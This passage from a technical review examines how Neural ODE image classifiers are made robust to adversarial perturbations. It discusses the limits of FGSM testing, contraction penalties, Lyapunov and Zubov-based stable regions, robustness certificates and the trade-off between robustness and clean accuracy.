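All the attacks in this study take a single step. FGSM computes the gradient at the clean image and moves every pixel by the full budget, so it can overshoot. For example, suppose changing one pixel by ξ gives the correct class a lead of 0.4 − 2ξ + 2ξ² over its rival, and the budget is 1. The lead falls at first, so FGSM moves to ξ = 1, where the lead is 0.4 again and the label is unchanged. An attack with steps of 0.1 stops near ξ = 0.5, where the lead is −0.1 and the network gives the wrong answer.

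Testing only with FGSM can make a network look more robust than it is. When Kang and colleagues gave an ordinary Neural ODE the fixed final layer, its accuracy on MNIST under FGSM rose from 31.4% to 52.8%. Under PGD with the same budget of 0.3, it rose only from 0.29% to 0.30%.

Correcting A has a better theoretical basis than that final layer, because it lowers a bound that applies to every attack. But how much it helps against stronger attacks is unknown, and the attack budgets on colour images are small. The largest on CIFAR-10 was 0.006, about a fifth of the standard 0.031, and even that reduced the corrected network's accuracy to 47.3%.

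The paper derives a bound that could be used in a robustness certificate. For the MNIST networks, the output changes by at most e^δ·‖A₁‖ times the change in the input, where A₁ is the first layer's matrix. Combined with the gaps between the logits, this bound would give a safe radius for every image. However, the paper reports accuracy under attack rather than certified accuracy, which would count only the images whose safe radius exceeds the attack's maximum perturbation size. A certificate would also need a proven upper bound on the corrected matrix's growth rate, which the search for the worst slopes does not provide.

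### Contraction as a training penalty

Zakwan and colleagues encourage contraction during training without changing the matrix afterwards. They report that, compared with an ordinary Neural ODE, this raised average test accuracy on MNIST and FashionMNIST by up to 30% under adversarial attack and up to 34% under noise.

The two proposed penalties differ in what a designer can conclude from them. The first computes the Jacobian at the states that training images pass through and penalises any growth rate above the target. Even a penalty of zero shows contraction only near those states, and an attacked image may follow a different path.

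The second penalises violations of their Gershgorin condition on the weights. If this penalty is exactly zero at the end of training, the condition holds and trajectories approach each other from every starting point. This would give a growth bound below 1 that a certificate could use. A small positive penalty does not guarantee this, so one has to check the final weights. Zakwan and colleagues also describe a method that always satisfies the condition. It lowers each diagonal entry of the weight matrix just enough to meet the condition and trains the other entries freely.

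They criticise designs like SONet because asymptotic stability allows trajectories to move arbitrarily far apart before they converge. They accept that contraction also has a disadvantage, since it eventually draws all inputs to the same state. With a finite T and a moderate contraction rate, the classes can stay different enough for the final layer to tell them apart.

### Matching stable regions to classes

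A stable equilibrium protects an image only if the region it attracts belongs to the right class. Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) argue in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* that earlier methods do not ensure this because they impose stability without considering where the decision boundaries lie.

These methods rely on a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and should decrease along trajectories. A typical condition is V' ≤ −κV for some κ > 0, which gives V(T) ≤ e^{−κT}V(0). LyaNet (Rodriguez et al., 2022) turns such a condition into a training loss, and Luo and colleagues credit it with faster convergence and better robustness. The bound on V(T) is guaranteed only for trajectories that satisfy the condition throughout, and a training loss measures this only at sampled states.

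FI-ODE, a later method, is designed for forward invariance, meaning that no trajectory leaves a chosen region. Luo and colleagues describe it as imposing stability constraints on regions where a predetermined Lyapunov function stays below some level. Forward invariance can give a certificate without any bound on growth. Take the scalar equation x' = x − x³ and the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. The velocity is 0.375 at the lower end and −1.875 at the upper end, so it points inwards at both and no trajectory can leave. If the final layer assigns a class by the sign of x, an input whose state starts at 0.9 keeps its label when that starting state changes by up to 0.4, for every T. The growth rate at x = 0.5 is positive, 1 − 3·0.25 = 0.25, so a bound based on the worst growth rate in the interval would get weaker as T increased.

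In one dimension, the proof requires checking only the region's two boundary points. With more units, the boundary is a surface, and the proof requires showing that the velocity points inwards everywhere on it. Sampling is enough only with a bound on how much the velocity can change between neighbouring samples, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Luo and colleagues let the network learn the regions. Their design, Zubov-Net, has an equilibrium and a Lyapunov function V for each class, and these functions also serve as the classifier. To make the learned regions match the true regions of attraction, they use a theorem by Zubov. Let W = 1 − e^{−V}. Under mild conditions, the set where W is below 1 is exactly the region of attraction if

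W' = −Φ·(1 − W)

along trajectories, for some function Φ that is positive away from the equilibrium. For example, in x' = −x + x³ the origin attracts all states between −1 and 1. The function W = x² satisfies W' = −2x²(1 − x²), so the equation holds with Φ = 2x², and W is below 1 on exactly that interval.

Training penalises deviations from Zubov's equation, classification errors and overlap between regions. To find overlaps, the algorithm moves outwards from each equilibrium in many directions until W reaches a set level. Luo and colleagues report high clean accuracy on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and better robustness than competing methods to random noise and several kinds of attack. They also prove that minimising the training loss yields a certified robustness margin. But a low loss at sampled points does not show that Zubov's equation holds between them, so certifying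 a particular trained network would require a further check.

The functions V in Zubov-Net are convex, so the regions they define are convex too. Luo and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on the probability that a convex region can separate two sets of random points. The bound is practically zero at realistic sizes, such as 5,000 images in one class, 45,000 in the others and 512 features, the usual number for a ResNet-18. For these class sizes, it guarantees separation only with at least 5,001 features. The bound assumes that features are uniformly random, which trained features are not, so convex regions may still work well, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

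### What robustness costs in accuracy

The condition's effect on clean accuracy is clearest in the nonexpansive form, because its growth bound is 1 whatever the weights. Compared with the plain network, its clean accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower on MNIST, 4.9 lower on FashionMNIST and 1.0 lower on SVHN, but 0.5 higher on CIFAR-10. Its 90.2% on MNIST is slightly below the roughly 92% that a linear classifier reaches, so the differential equation contributed nothing to clean accuracy there. The SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks have three convolutional layers before the differential equation, and these layers could compensate for its limitations.

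This pattern fits De Marinis and colleagues' finding that flexible outer layers can compensate for a limited differential equation. Limits on both parts rule out steep functions, but a limit on steepness alone doesn't rule out any classifier. For any boundary between two classes, the signed distance to that boundary gives the same labels and never changes by more than 1 per unit of input distance. The nonexpansive form is more restrictive than such a limit, because with constant weights its state can only move downhill on a convex function.

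Training also reduces accuracy. Suppose that the gap between two logits can change by at most 1 per unit of input distance. An image 0.7 away from the boundary then has a gap of at most 0.7, which gives the correct class a probability of at most 67%. The cross-entropy loss penalizes this low confidence even though the label is right. Training can reduce the loss by widening the gaps for easy images, but the network may then misclassify some difficult ones.

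Multiplying the final layer by 10 would raise that probability to 99.9% but leave the certified radius unchanged, because the gap and the distance between the weight vectors both grow tenfold. Fixing the norm of the final layer at 1, as in the experiments with corrected matrices, therefore does not improve the certificate of a given network. The scale does affect which network training produces, since a small scale rewards wide margins and a large one rewards correct labels on difficult images. A designer can use this scale, together with δ, to choose how much accuracy to trade for robustness.

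Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, typically by more than 10 points, according to Huang and colleagues. SONet and SODEF both seemed to achieve robustness without this loss, with clean accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. Stronger attacks removed SONet's robustness. The SODEF network that Croce and colleagues tested had inherited both its robustness and its lower clean accuracy, about 85%, from TRADES.
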